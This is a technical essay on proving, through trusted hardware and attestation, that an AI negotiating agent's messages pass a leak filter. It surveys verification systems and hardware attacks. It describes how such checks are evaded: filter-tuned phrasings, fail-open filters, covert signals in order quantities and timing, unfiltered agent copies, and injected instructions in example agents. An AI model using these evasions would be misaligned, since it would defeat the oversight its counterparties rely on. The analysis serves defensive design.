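The machine with the enclave cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times as much as the ordinary machine that Jin and colleagues chose for comparison, which cost $0.0104. But they compared a mid-sized machine with one of the smallest that Amazon rents out. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) lists the same mid-sized type without an enclave at $0.19 an hour, so the difference comes almost entirely from the machine's size. An enclave does need a larger machine, because its whole system has to fit in memory. Renting the machine for a four-day negotiation would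 cost about $18 instead of $1.

### How a valid report can mislead

Jin and colleagues' tampering tests, described earlier, confirm that the hashes and signatures work. The tests did not include an attempt to get an unaltered program to sign an unfiltered message, which is what a dishonest buyer would try.

The wrapper sent each text to Llama Guard 3 outside the enclave, through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to companies hosting language models. The measurement covers the code that makes the call but not the model's weights. The report therefore shows that the wrapper called OpenRouter and acted on the reply, but the supplier has to trust OpenRouter that the reply came from Llama Guard 3. Jin and colleagues point out that the wrapper can check the service's TLS certificate, which would stop the buyer from substituting its own server, but they leave it to the user to decide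 whether to trust the service.

An outside filter depends on a connection to OpenRouter, which the buyer can cut at any time because it controls the network cable. If the wrapper lets messages through when the filter doesn't answer, the buyer can bypass the filter this way and still collect valid reports. The supplier's reader should check that the wrapper blocks a message when the call to the filter fails. Confidentiality also suffers, because OpenRouter receives the text of every message and the company behind the agent's model receives the cost data. The foundry must either accept that both companies receive this information or insist on a filter and a model that run inside the TEE.

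The buyer can also exploit the public filter by running its own copy, trying a thousand ways of hinting at a price, and writing the ones that pass into the agent's private prompt, which the supplier never sees. In Jin and colleagues' example, a financial news agent presents valid proofs alongside false advice. Even on messages not tuned to evade it, Llama Guard 3 missed nearly half of the unsafe chats. Loki missed 19 per cent of the false claims, and 29 per cent of its alarms were wrong.

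An agent that can run commands inside the enclave can also defeat the proof. Sahara AI, where several of the system's developers work, says in its post *ClawGuard* that the assurance holds only "assuming no arbitrary command execution inside the enclave". In Jin and colleagues' system, the local server that requests reports accepts any text a caller supplies. Accepting the private agent only as text does not stop it from running commands if the measured image contains a tool for doing so, because a text prompt can tell the agent to use that tool.

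Suppose the agent calls a tool that emails costs.xlsx to the freight company as an attachment. A filter that checks the text of the tool call receives the file's name but not its contents, so the wrapper would also have to open the file and pass the contents to the filter.

A safer wrapper would request each report itself, after the filter's verdict, and hash more than the request and the response. For the foundry, a suitable value would be

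*d* = H(nonce ‖ message number ‖ recipient ‖ message ‖ verdict)

The recipient matters because disclosing $41.70 is harmless in a message to the foundry, which already knows its own costs, but a breach in a message to a rival. The filter needs the recipient's name for the same reason. Including the message number in the hash prevents the buyer from presenting the report for message 16 as the report for message 17 when the two texts are identical.

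### Evidence about calls to outside models and tools

Jin and colleagues' agent depends on an outside model, an outside filter and sometimes a web search. In *VET Your Agent*, Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025) present Verifiable Execution Traces (VET), a system for agents like this one, whose operators run only a little code of their own and buy the rest as online services. They assume that the operator may swap the model, invent outputs or hide results, and they cite reports of developers who impersonated their own agents for financial gain.

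VET starts from an agent identity document, which lists the agent's model and each of its tools together with the means of checking it. The entry for a model contains:

- the model's version and web address;
- hashes of the code that builds requests and of the code that reads responses;
- the type of evidence the operator will supply, and the public key for checking it.

The agent's identifier is the hash of the whole document, so an operator that changes any entry also changes the identifier. *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a cryptographic commitment to the agent's program as the identifier, and a zero-knowledge proof that the running program matches the commitment.

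Each entry can rely on a different kind of evidence. Grigor and colleagues prove that the combined evidence is sound if every part is sound, but only against attackers that every part can withstand. If the evidence for the model depends on an independent witness and the evidence for a price feed depends on an Intel chip, an operator that corrupts the witness or breaks the chip can forge part of the record.

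For online services, they recommend Web Proofs. The buyer can't simply save a copy of its encrypted conversation with the server, because both ends of a TLS connection hold the same encryption keys. With those keys the buyer could write the server's replies itself, and nobody could tell them from real ones. A Web Proof brings in a third party called a notary:

1. The buyer's computer and the notary jointly operate the client's end of the connection, using a protocol in which neither can complete the session alone. Only the buyer's computer can read the text.
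2. The notary signs a cryptographic commitment to the transcript.
3. The buyer reveals selected parts of the transcript to the supplier and hides the rest, such as its password for the service or its private prompt.
4. The supplier checks the revealed parts against the notary's signature and the server's identity. It also checks that the request and response fit the code named in the identity document.

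The server handles an ordinary TLS connection and needs no changes. In principle, the buyer could use a Web Proof, without a TEE, to show that it sent the text of message 17 to the agreed filter's address and received the answer "safe". Grigor and colleagues did not test a filter this way, but a filter that runs as an online service fits their definition of a tool.

The other option for online services is a TEE proxy, a program in a TEE that relays requests to the server and signs a record of what passed through. It is faster than a Web Proof, but the proxy handles the text unencrypted, so secrecy depends on the hardware. Grigor and colleagues point out that some attacks on TEEs can read data without changing what the program does, so they recommend proxies for public information such as market prices and Web Proofs for anything secret. Jin and colleagues propose a measured wrapper that makes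 its own calls and checks the server's certificate. This wrapper already does what a TEE proxy does, so a supplier that trusts it has little need for a Web Proof.

With a Web Proof, the supplier has to trust the notary, because a notary that colludes with the buyer can sign a conversation that never took place. Grigor and colleagues call this trust "strictly weaker" than the trust a TEE requires. That claim is reasonable for secrecy, because the notary can't read the text, but it seems wrong for authenticity. They acknowledge that a stolen notary key would undermine the proofs.

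They suggest splitting the notary's role among several organizations or running the notary in a TEE. The TEE version made a 32-message session 12 per cent slower. The foundry could also run the notary itself, since it would learn nothing about the buyer's text, but it should not accept a notary that the buyer runs.

### How much slower the calls become

Grigor and colleagues timed calls to five models, using requests of 500 bytes and replies of one kilobyte.

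| Model | Direct call | TEE proxy | Web Proof, 1st message | Web Proof, 32nd message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.18 s | 2.29 s | 3.30 s | 7.30 s |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 s | 1.97 s | 2.46 s | 6.61 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 s | 4.68 s | 5.34 s | 8.86 s |
| Mistral 3B | 0.75 s | 0.76 s | 1.33 s | 5.94 s |
| Mistral 8B | 0.90 s | 1.06 s | 1.59 s | 6.03 s |

The paper describes Web Proofs as typically taking less than three times as long as a direct call. That is true of every model's first message, but by the 32nd message four of the five models take more than three times as long, and Mistral 3B takes nearly eight times as long. The average over a session is lower. A 32-message session with Claude Haiku 4.5 took 136 seconds, 2.4 times the estimated total of about 58 seconds for 32 direct calls at the speed in the table.

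The delay grows because each request to a language model service repeats the whole conversation so far, and the notary has to process all of it. A newer, larger model would not slow the notary's work.

Notaries also limit how much text they handle. The public notary in the tests accepted 4 kilobytes of requests and 16 kilobytes of replies per session, and the notaries that Grigor and colleagues ran accepted 64 kilobytes each way. One of the buyer's 500-token messages is about 2 kilobytes. If the replies are equally long and the agent keeps everything in one conversation, a request will exceed 64 kilobytes after about 16 exchanges, before counting the foundry's cost data. Grigor and colleagues suggest having the agent summarize older messages, as coding assistants already do. A filter that checks each message separately avoids the problem, because its request contains only that message and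 would fit within even the public notary's limit.

VeriTrade is a trading agent built to show how the parts fit together. It fetches cryptocurrency prices and betting-market odds through a TEE proxy, because those data are public. It then asks Claude Haiku 4.5 what to trade and documents the answer with a Web Proof, because the request contains a secret access key and may contain a private prompt. Finally, it places the trade on an online exchange and publishes the evidence with it for anyone to check. An authenticated decision took 5.8 seconds on average over 20 runs, compared with 4.2 seconds when a TEE proxy also handled the model call. The difference hardly matters for an agent that trades occasionally or for a negotiation that lasts several days.

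### What the API provider could still get away with

In VET, Grigor and colleagues assume that every outside service behaves as advertised and does not collude with the operator. A Web Proof shows which server returned a given text in response to a given request. If the request names Claude Haiku 4.5, the supplier learns that Anthropic's server accepted and answered it, but not which weights produced the answer or whether Anthropic altered the text before returning it.

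This seems acceptable when the provider is a large company with many customers and no interest in the price of castings. With an intermediary such as OpenRouter, the proof covers only the intermediary's server, not the company that runs the model. If the buyer owns the server, the proof is worthless, because the buyer could register a respectable-sounding domain, run a program there that answers "safe" to everything, and present valid Web Proofs of every call. The supplier therefore has to check the addresses in the identity document as carefully as it would check a wrapper's source code.

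Even if the provider is honest, a buyer can choose which answers to show. Suppose the filter is a language model that blocks a particular message nine times out of ten. If the buyer submits the message 20 times and the verdicts are independent, it has an 88 per cent chance of getting at least one "safe" verdict, with a genuine Web Proof of it. Grigor and colleagues acknowledge that VET does not prevent an operator from replaying old proofs or presenting them selectively. They describe their result as authentication of outputs and leave the agent's independence from its host to later work. A measured wrapper can prevent repeated attempts by calling the filter once per message and keeping a count.

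### Attesting a test result instead of a filter

Other systems use the same hardware to prove something about the model that wrote the message, usually its score on a test. Companies often describe the models they publish in short documents called model cards, which readers have to take on trust. *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) runs the training or the test inside an Intel SGX enclave, and the hardware signs the result together with hashes of the model and the data. It also adds an "inference card", which ties one output to the model and the input that produced it. Jin and colleagues borrowed their account of attestation from this paper.

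A computer cannot measure some facts, such as where a dataset came from. For those, Duddu and colleagues rely on signed certificates from an outside organization, so the counterparty has to trust both that organization and the chip maker.

Schnabl and colleagues applied the method to safety tests in which the model's owner and the auditor don't trust each other. The owner wants to keep the weights secret, and the auditor wants to keep the test questions secret so the owner can't train on them. Both encrypt their material and send it to an enclave, which runs the test and publishes a report linking the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions to the score. When somebody later uses the model, a second enclave checks that the model's hash matches the published one and returns each answer with a report that covers the model, the prompt, the answer and the score.

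Schnabl and colleagues' prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B in a Nitro enclave, which has no access to a GPU. It produced 1.84 tokens per second, so one of the buyer's 500-token messages would take four and a half minutes. In the enclave, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, which is 48 times the $0.12 they cost on a GPU. The paper's lower figure of 21.7 times is for the same work on an ordinary processor without an enclave. Schnabl and colleagues expect GPUs with TEE support to bring the overhead down to about five times.

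In *PAL\*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) used such a GPU, an Nvidia H100, with an Intel TDX processor. For a single prompt to Llama 3.1 8B, their system raised the running time from 14.5 to 43.3 seconds, mainly because it had to hash 15 gigabytes of model weights. The task took three times as long, but they report the overhead as 66 per cent because they divide the added time by the new total. In a session of 50 prompts, the system hashed the weights only once, and the time rose from 227 to 256 seconds. On their measure, the overhead for such sessions was 4 to 11 per cent, depending on the model.

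Chantasantitam and colleagues also define separate proofs for a single answer and for an answer within a conversation. The conversation proof includes a hash of all earlier prompts and answers. An agent needs this second kind because each message it writes depends on the messages before it.

The test score the foundry receives is an average over questions chosen beforehand. A model that refused to leak secrets in 98 per cent of test cases may still leak one in message 17, especially if the buyer's private prompt tells it to, and without a filter nothing would stop the message. A filter can stop it whatever the model was told to do. Jin and colleagues add that an operator can adopt a new filter without repeating a full audit, whereas every change to an audited model gives it a new hash and requires a new test.

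Schnabl and colleagues offer a shortcut in which an enclave certifies that a smaller model is a compressed version of the full one, and the smaller model is tested in its place. In their trial, the compressed model answered 51.4 per cent of general knowledge questions correctly, against 58.9 per cent for the uncompressed model on the GPU. Given that gap, a counterparty should ask for a test of the exact weights it will deal with.

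The foundry could combine the two methods by testing the filter itself. It would write 200 messages that leak a price in various ways and send them, encrypted, to an enclave that holds the buyer's filter. If the filter caught 180 of them, the enclave would sign a statement containing the filter's hash and a catch rate of 90 per cent, with a margin of error of about four percentage points. A second set, made up of harmless messages, would give the rate of false alarms. During the negotiation, the wrapper's report for message 17 would contain the same filter hash.

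The foundry would then have evidence of how well the filter works without reading its code, and the buyer could not tune its filter to test messages it had never seen. Chantasantitam and colleagues describe chaining proofs this way, though for models rather than filters. The buyer could still search for phrasings the foundry had not thought of, so the 90 per cent is probably an upper limit on the filter's performance against a determined leaker.

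All three audit systems need access to the model's weights, because the hardware has to hash them. If the buyer's agent uses a closed model through an online service, only the company that owns the model can produce the evidence, and it would have to run the model in a TEE for its customers. A Web Proof doesn't require that company's cooperation, but the supplier then has to trust the company to run the model it names.

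## Showing that nothing goes around the filter

Suppose that 18 of the agent's 40 messages went to the foundry, each with a valid report. The foundry knows that the filter handled those 18. But each report covers only the message it is attached to, so the foundry learns nothing about a message that reached a rival without one. The foundry requires that no message to anyone disclose the unit cost. For that it needs complete mediation, which includes the claim that no message went around the filter, and the buyer has no message to which it could attach evidence for that claim.

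The gap shows in Grigor and colleagues' definition of soundness for VET, which requires that a dishonest host be unable to make a verifier accept a message the declared agent didn't produce. The definition applies only to messages submitted for checking, so a host that leaks a secret and submits nothing has not violated it.

### The ways around

The simplest way for the buyer to get around the filter is to run a second copy of the agent, with the same model and prompts, on another server without the filter. The attested copy keeps writing filtered messages, and its reports do not change.

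A single copy may also have more than one route out of the machine. The wrapper might filter email and chat while another program on the machine sends data out through error logs to a monitoring company, software update checks or domain name lookups.

The agent can also leak information through messages that the filter permits. Suppose it asks a rival foundry to quote for 5,041 castings, and the next day changes the order to 5,070. Both requests look ordinary and pass the filter, but a rival that knows to read the last two digits learns that the unit cost is $41.70. The wrapper could round all quantities to the nearest hundred, but the agent could still signal through other choices. There are 10,000 prices below $100, so 14 yes-or-no signals are enough to pick out one of them (2¹⁴ is 16,384). The agent could send one signal per message by opening with "Hello" or "Good morning", or by writing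 in an odd or an even minute. The buyer itself may be reading these signals, since it runs the network and sees when each encrypted message leaves. A wrapper that sends fixed forms at fixed times reduces this leakage but can't eliminate it as long as the agent chooses what to offer. Sender and reader must agree on the code beforehand, so this route is more useful to a dishonest buyer than to a careless one.

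The buyer can also hold messages back. It could let the agent draft ten offers and forward the one it likes best, and all ten would be genuine and filtered. Withholding messages doesn't expose any secrets, but it matters when the two firms have agreed that the agent must do something, such as tell the foundry about any attempt to extract its data, because the buyer can drop the warning.

Finally, the wrapper may have a fault that lets the agent bypass the filter, and a capable agent may find it without the buyer's help.

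Grigor and colleagues assume a host that can do much of this, and that can also tamper with inputs and delay or reorder outputs. VET authenticates the outputs that somebody presents, but guarantees nothing about messages that never arrive. The further goal, which Grigor and colleagues call aspirational, is host-independent autonomy. It requires that every output a verifier can observe can be authenticated, and that the host has no covert way to significantly influence the agent's decisions, for instance through suppression or timing.

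Even the aspirational goal would not be enough for the foundry, because that goal covers only outputs the verifier can observe, and the foundry can't observe an email from the buyer to a rival.

No report can prove that a company has no other computers. But the buyer can make a second copy useless for a particular purpose by ensuring that only the attested wrapper holds something the purpose requires. In the foundry's case, that could be a signing key or the cost data.

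### A signing key that only the wrapper holds

The argument for the signing key has four premises:

1. The wrapper creates a key pair inside the TEE after launch, and the private half never leaves.
2. The attestation report contains a hash of the public half, so the foundry knows that the key belongs to a machine running the agreed code.
3. The wrapper signs a message only after the filter has passed it.
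4. Recipients treat an unsigned message as if it had never arrived.

If all four hold, every message that a recipient acts on has been through the filter. An unfiltered copy of the agent can still write offers, but nobody will honour them. This arrangement is also faster than producing a report for each message, because an ordinary digital signature takes a small fraction of a millisecond.

The foundry can check the first three premises from the report and the source code, as long as the hardware is sound. The fourth depends on people outside the machine. For offers, the two firms can write into their agreement that the buyer is bound only by offers signed with this key. For payments, the bank has to cooperate.

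Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) examine payments in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, a framework for enforcing agreements with AI agents. A protected program holds the account's credentials and records each payment instruction in a register before sending it to the payment provider. The order matters because the provider may charge the account before its acknowledgement comes back. They prove that the register contains every instruction the provider has received, provided two conditions hold. The first is that only this program can change the register, and it never removes or alters an entry. The second is that no instruction can reach the provider by another path. If somebody in the buyer's finance department also has the password to the account, the proof no longer applies.

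A rule that limits a total needs more care. Suppose the filter limits the buyer's total orders to $200,000. The buyer can start the same attested image twice, and each copy will have its own key and running total. Together they can order $400,000 without either filter passing a forbidden order. A supplier can prevent this in its own dealings by accepting only one key for the whole negotiation. If the orders go to different suppliers, the suppliers would have to compare keys, or the bank would have to enforce the limit.

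The signing key does not prevent leaks, because the fourth premise fails. Unlike an offer or a payment instruction, which the recipient must accept, a disclosure takes effect when somebody reads it. A rival has good reason to read an unsigned email that gives the foundry's unit cost as $41.70, and it loses little by reading it if the figure is false.

### Releasing the data only to attested code

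Against a leak, the foundry can use its control over the cost data, which it hasn't handed over yet. The argument again has four premises:

1. The wrapper creates an encryption key pair inside the TEE, and the report contains a hash of the public half.
2. The foundry checks the report and encrypts the data so that only the private key can open them.
3. The TEE hides the decrypted data from the buyer, including while the agent's model processes them on a GPU.
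4. Every way out of the protected machine passes through the filter.

The data can then leave only in a form the filter has passed. The buyer may run as many other agents as it likes, since none of them will have the data. Its staff can't disclose the data by phone either, because they have never seen it.

The fourth premise is probably the hardest to check. Data can leave through log files, crash reports and anything the machine writes to the buyer's disk. It can also leave through an outside model service, as Ciliberto and colleagues point out, however strictly the wrapper controls the agent's other actions. The code is much easier to review if the agent has no network access of its own and a single program handles all outgoing data.

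The agent's messages to its own side also need filtering. The buyer will want a recommendation, which will depend on the foundry's data. If the agent has seen the foundry's costs and advises an offer of $43.50, the buyer can infer that the foundry would probably accept about that much. The foundry has to tolerate this leak in order to negotiate, but it can have the wrapper limit the number of recommendations so that the buyer can't request one for each of 50 different order sizes. If the decryption key exists only in memory, the buyer can't reset that limit by restarting the machine, because the new instance can't open the old data.

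Releasing data this way protects only what the buyer didn't already know. If a former employee of the foundry told the buyer last year that the castings cost about $42 to make, the buyer can pass that figure on whenever it likes. If a rival then quotes a suspiciously well-judged price, the foundry can't tell whether the information came from the former employee or the newly released data.

A stricter option for some data is to keep them from the agent as well. In Ciliberto and colleagues' running example, the protected program holds a traveller's passport. The agent can have it sent to a consulate but never sees its contents, so it can't hide the passport number in a hotel booking. The foundry could protect technical drawings this way if the agent only needs to forward them, but not cost figures, which the agent has to reason about to find the savings.

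### Acts that need neither the key nor the data

Some harmful acts require nothing that the wrapper holds. An unfiltered agent could post a rumour that the foundry is close to bankruptcy, and its readers would not look for a signature. It could send the foundry's customers false complaints about quality. It could also agree with other buyers to hold down the price of castings, since cartel members who trust each other do not need attested messages.

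Attestation can't establish that a buyer's promise such as "none of our agents will spread false rumours about suppliers" is true. The buyer can offer evidence for a narrower promise about the agent that holds a particular key or particular data.

Ciliberto and colleagues call the two kinds of restriction *isolation* and *custody*. Isolation confines an agent so that it can act only through tools that the protected program checks. Custody confines a resource, such as an account or a document, so that nobody can use it except through those tools. In their words, it applies complete mediation "to the resource rather than to the agent". Isolation alone gives the foundry little protection, because the buyer can always run another agent that isn't confined. Custody prevents that agent from bypassing the tools to use the resource. But the foundry can't place its reputation in custody, so an unconfined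 agent with an internet connection could still spread the false rumour.

### What a missing number can reveal

For messages that do pass through the wrapper, the foundry can detect many omissions by having the wrapper number them. The wrapper gives every outgoing message the next number, whoever the recipient is, and updates a running value much as the AMD chip does when it hashes memory pages:

cₙ = H(cₙ₋₁ ‖ n ‖ recipient ‖ kₙ ‖ verdict)

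Here kₙ is a cryptographic commitment to the text of message n, with a random value added to hide the text. The wrapper signs n and cₙ for each message. At the end of the negotiation, the buyer gives the foundry the log, which lists the number, recipient, commitment and verdict for every message. The foundry recomputes the chain and can also open the commitments for the 18 messages it received.

Suppose there were 40 messages and the buyer has something to hide:

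| What the buyer did | What the foundry finds |
|---|---|
| Held back message 7, intended for the foundry | Entry 7 names the foundry, but no message 7 arrived |
| Deleted entry 23, a message to a rival | The numbers jump from 22 to 24 |
| Put a false entry in place of number 23 | The numbers are complete, but the chain doesn't give the signed value |
| Handed over only the first 38 entries | Everything matches the value signed after message 38 |
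| Restored an old copy of the wrapper's saved state and had messages 31 to 40 written again | Everything matches |
| Leaked the price from a second agent, or by phone | Everything matches |

The foundry can detect the shortened log by sending the wrapper a nonce and asking for a signed statement of the current number. If the answer is 40, two entries are missing. The buyer can block the request, and the foundry then can't distinguish fraud from a power cut, so the two firms should agree beforehand that a missing answer counts as a failed check. Somebody who reads the log later can't use this check, so Grigor and colleagues suggest timestamps or a randomness beacon, a public service that issues a new unpredictable number at regular intervals. An entry containing one of these numbers must have been written after the number was issued.

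The buyer can restore an old state if the wrapper saves its key and message number on the buyer's disk to survive a restart. Suppose the buyer copies the disk after message 30, lets the agent write ten more messages, dislikes them and puts the copy back. The wrapper then continues from message 31 with the same key, so it signs two different versions of that message. Together they would prove the manipulation, but the buyer never forwarded the first one. If the wrapper keeps its key only in memory, a restart produces a new key, which the foundry will notice. The alternative is a trusted counter that only goes up and that the buyer can't reset. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that attaches the value of such a counter to every log entry, so it detects an old copy when it reads the log back.

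The log is more useful if it includes the messages that the filter blocked. A foundry that sees twelve blocked attempts to send a price to a rival can withdraw before one gets through. The wrapper should also include in each reply a hash of the last message it received from the foundry. Otherwise the buyer could withhold the foundry's messages from the agent without the foundry being able to tell.

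None of this helps with the last row of the table. The wrapper can number only the messages it handles.

### A proof before every action

The framework that Ciliberto and colleagues published in October 2026 combines isolation with custody. The two parties write their contract in a formal language. They use remote attestation to check the Airlock, the program that will enforce the contract, and then hand over whatever the contract protects. The agent runs inside the Airlock and can reach the outside world only through a fixed set of tools. Each time it calls a tool, it must supply a mathematical proof that the contract will hold throughout the call. A small program checks the proof, and if it finds an error, the call doesn't run.

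In one example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The agent may commit at most €2,000, including fees, and may send the passport only to the consulate. It may book a hotel only if a language model rates it at least 7 out of 10, using a model and prompt that both sides chose in advance. The Airlock holds the passport and the agency's €300 fee.

The agent in the example tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, and the Airlock rejects the call because the hotel has no rating. The agent asks for a rating and gets a 5. It asks again, and the Airlock returns the 5 it has on record. Later, an email with a planted instruction tells the agent to send the passport to a different address. The agent tries to do so, but it has no valid proof because the address isn't on the approved list. The Airlock doesn't have to detect that the agent is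 after a commission or that the email is a trick. Once the agent has confirmed bookings for all three nights and the visa, it can prove that the job is complete, and the Airlock pays the €300 without asking the family. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass first, the family gets the money back.

The statement that the agent has to prove comes from the Airlock, so the agent can't substitute an easier one. Let C(s) mean that state s satisfies the contract, and let D(i, s, s′) mean that a tool called with input i in state s might lead to state s′. The central requirement is

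for every s′: if D(i, s, s′), then C(s′)

Every state the call might produce must comply, including intermediate ones. The agent sees only part of the current state, so its proof must work for every compliant state consistent with what it can see. The model D must also allow at least one outcome, because otherwise a call that D doesn't cover would meet the requirement trivially. In the travel example, an agent that has already committed €900 can find a proof for a booking capped at €1,100 but not for one capped at €1,101.

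The writer of an ordinary filter has to foresee which actions could do harm. Here the parties state what must remain true, and the agent has to show that its next action keeps it true. The agent has the harder task, because checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one.

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the protections hold for any agent, including a malicious one, under seven assumptions:

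1. The checker accepts only valid proofs.
2. Each tool's model includes everything that can happen while the tool runs.
3. The Airlock's own control routine starts the contract in a compliant state and keeps it compliant between the agent's calls.
4. The Airlock runs as specified.
5. Its records remain true of the world.
6. The clauses, when they hold, provide the protection that the parties want.
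7. The agent can act only through the Airlock.

The design is attractive because none of these concerns the agent's intentions, but several depend on other companies. For example, if a payment provider charges more than the limit it was given, the records no longer match the account.

For the foundry, the sixth assumption looks like the weak point. No formula expresses "this message doesn't disclose our unit cost". The firms would have to appoint what the paper calls an expert, a fixed procedure like the one that rates the hotels, and agree in the contract to accept its verdict as true. The theorem would then guarantee that every message had passed, but the foundry would still have to ask how good the filter is. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that somebody could write a hotel description to get a good rating. Recording each verdict prevents the agent from resubmitting the same text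 until it passes, but the agent could still reword it.

The paper is also inconsistent about who should run the Airlock. The introduction gives the job to a third party that both sides trust. Later, the paper says anyone may host it, because the parties check what runs and not who runs it. That would let even the buyer host it, but the arrangement is safe only if the hardware can withstand attacks by its owner.

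The evidence so far is mathematical. Ciliberto and colleagues have formalised the framework in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, but they report no measurements of agents using the framework. An agent that can't find a proof can't act, so an Airlock might be perfectly safe but useless. They propose to measure how often agents find proofs in time, what resources this takes and whether the contracts match what people meant. They add that the test must count completed tasks as well as violations, so that a system can't score well by rejecting everything.

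### A policy check on every tool call

Bodea and colleagues built and measured a simpler system, Omega, which hosts many agents in one confidential virtual machine on an AMD processor. It runs the language model on an Nvidia GPU with its own protection, so no prompt has to go to an outside model company. The agents have no direct access to the network or the disk. When an agent wants to use a tool or contact another agent, it sends a request to a more privileged program, the orchestrator, which checks the request against a policy before passing it on.

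A policy can list the permitted servers and functions, restrict a function's arguments, limit the number of calls or require a user's confirmation. The foundry could ask for a policy that allows email to four named addresses and forbids web searches, which would stop the search for castings at 41.70. But these rules compare numbers, lists and text patterns, so an email to the freight company that paraphrased the price would pass.

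Omega also meets the main requirement for releasing data. The free field of its attestation report covers the user's nonce, a hash of the GPU's report and a hash of a public key, and the user encrypts requests with a secret derived from that key. Each result comes with another report that covers the model, the policies, the input and the output, so a counterparty that received it could check which rules applied.

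Bodea and colleagues used Tamarin, a program for analysing security protocols, to prove that in this exchange a user who accepts the report has a result from a genuine Omega instance, and that an attacker on the network learns neither the request nor the result. The proof assumes that the hardware's own attestation works. It covers the exchange of reports and keys, and doesn't show that an agent can't get around the policy check.

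They then tested the policies against agents whose context contained a malicious instruction. Each type of attack had 20 user prompts, and the results are averages over ten runs with GPT OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI:

| Attack | Success without a policy | Success with a policy |
|---|---|---|
| Sending private data out | 99.5% | 0% |
| Repeating a legitimate action, such as a purchase | 90% | 0% |
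| Opening forbidden files | 100% | 0% |
| Using privileged tools | 99.5% | 0% |
| Changing the plan, such as the amount of a transfer | 100% | 0%, if the user refuses to confirm |

Bodea and colleagues wrote a policy for each attack and used mock tools, so the zeros are weaker evidence than they look. The test shows that the engine applies its rules, but little about whether a buyer and a supplier would have thought of the right rules beforehand. Each check took about 40 milliseconds, compared with 1.67 seconds for a request to the model. The policies only partly restored the agent's accuracy. It made the correct tool call for 99 per cent of the prompts without an attack, 71 per cent with the malicious instruction, and 81 per cent with both the instruction and the policy.

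The prototype also departs from the design in a more serious way. In the design, the processor's privilege levels keep agents from accessing the orchestrator's memory, so an agent that breaks out of its sandbox still can't switch off the policy check. The prototype lacked this separation, and the tests ran without the boot process that measures each piece of software as it loads. Bodea and colleagues estimate that the separation would add at most 0.03 per cent to the running time, but nobody has yet tested whether it would stop an agent that tries to get around the orchestrator.

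Omega is designed to protect against a cloud company that controls the server's software. It doesn't defend against physical attacks or side channels, which are indirect signals, such as timing, that can reveal to an outsider what a protected program is doing. It therefore suits a buyer that rents its machine better than one that keeps the server in its own building.

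## How trusted hardware has been broken, and what that does to the proof

Omega excludes physical attacks, as is standard in the industry. Chip makers designed server TEEs for customers who rent computers from a cloud company and don't want its software or administrators to read their data. These customers still have to trust whoever controls the building. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's design, lists the machine's host as a party trusted not to physically attack the chip or its memory. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) explains that memory encryption defeats a thief who reads the memory modules offline, but that Intel and AMD exclude tampering with the hardware while it runs from their threat models.

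This arrangement suits the cloud customer, who has a contract with the host and can sue. The foundry has no such contract, and it suspects the customer. If the customer keeps the server in its own building, the chip maker's guarantee depends on the customer's good conduct. Flashbots, a company that runs TEE services for cryptocurrency traders, calls this the physical-access gap in *Mind the Gap*, and notes that the attestation looks the same whether the machine is in a large data centre or a garage. The gap is common. Chuang, Seto and colleagues, who describe an attack on current servers in *TEE.fail*, found that many applications had adopted TEEs precisely so that users would not have to trust the operator.

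### Memory encryption that repeats itself

Current server processors encrypt their memory deterministically, so under a given key, the same data at the same address always produce the same ciphertext. On an ordinary encrypted connection, the sender prevents this repetition by mixing a new value into each message.

Someone who watches the wires between the processor and its memory can't decrypt the data, but can see when a value repeats. Suppose the filter writes its verdict, "pass" or "block", to the same address after every message. The watcher sees one of two ciphertexts each time. If the first message is sent, the ciphertext written for it must mean "pass", and from then on the watcher can read every verdict.

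Cryptographic keys can leak in a similar way. Signing software looks up values in a table, and the key determines which ones. Chuang and colleagues learned to recognize the table's entries by their ciphertexts, and recovered an Intel attestation key while the machine produced a single signature.

Intel's older SGX design for personal computers didn't have this weakness, because it varied the encryption with every write. It also protected against replay, in which an attacker puts back old data. But Chuang and colleagues give its capacity as 512 megabytes, compared with a terabyte for the server version. Intel gave up the stronger protection to make room for larger programs, and the AI agents that now rely on TEEs need that room.

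### Attacks with cheap equipment

In late 2024, researchers demonstrated BadRAM, an attack that bypasses AMD's memory protection by making two addresses point to the same location in memory. SecurityWeek puts the cost of the equipment at $10. AMD responded with firmware that checks for duplicate addresses when the machine starts, and the attestation report now records that the check has finished.

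Some of the same researchers defeated that check in 2025 with Battering RAM. They used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its socket. KU Leuven, where several of the researchers are based, says it cost less than 50 euros. The board behaves normally at startup and redirects addresses only later, so the check finds nothing. The attack works on servers with DDR4 memory, the generation before DDR5. Intel acknowledges that the attack gives the attacker read and write access to memory that SGX protects, and the researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that it also lets the attacker replay encrypted memory.

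WireTap, which researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published at about the same time, only reads memory traffic and does not alter it. Their interposer also works on DDR4 memory, and SecurityWeek reports that anyone can build one from second-hand electronics for less than $1,000. The attack extracted a server's SGX attestation key within 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*.

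In October 2025, Chuang and colleagues at Georgia Tech and Purdue extended the method to DDR5 with TEE.fail. They again spent less than $1,000, though an earlier study had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000. They extracted attestation keys from Intel machines that had every available update and that Intel's attestation system rated as fully trusted. With one of these keys, they could use any computer to sign an SGX or TDX report with any content they liked.

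Nvidia's protection failed along with Intel's, because a GPU's report is useful only with a sound report from the CPU. Chuang and colleagues forged the CPU's report, paired it with an Nvidia report from a different computer, and ran the work on an unprotected GPU. The attestation check passed even though they had not broken Nvidia's chip.

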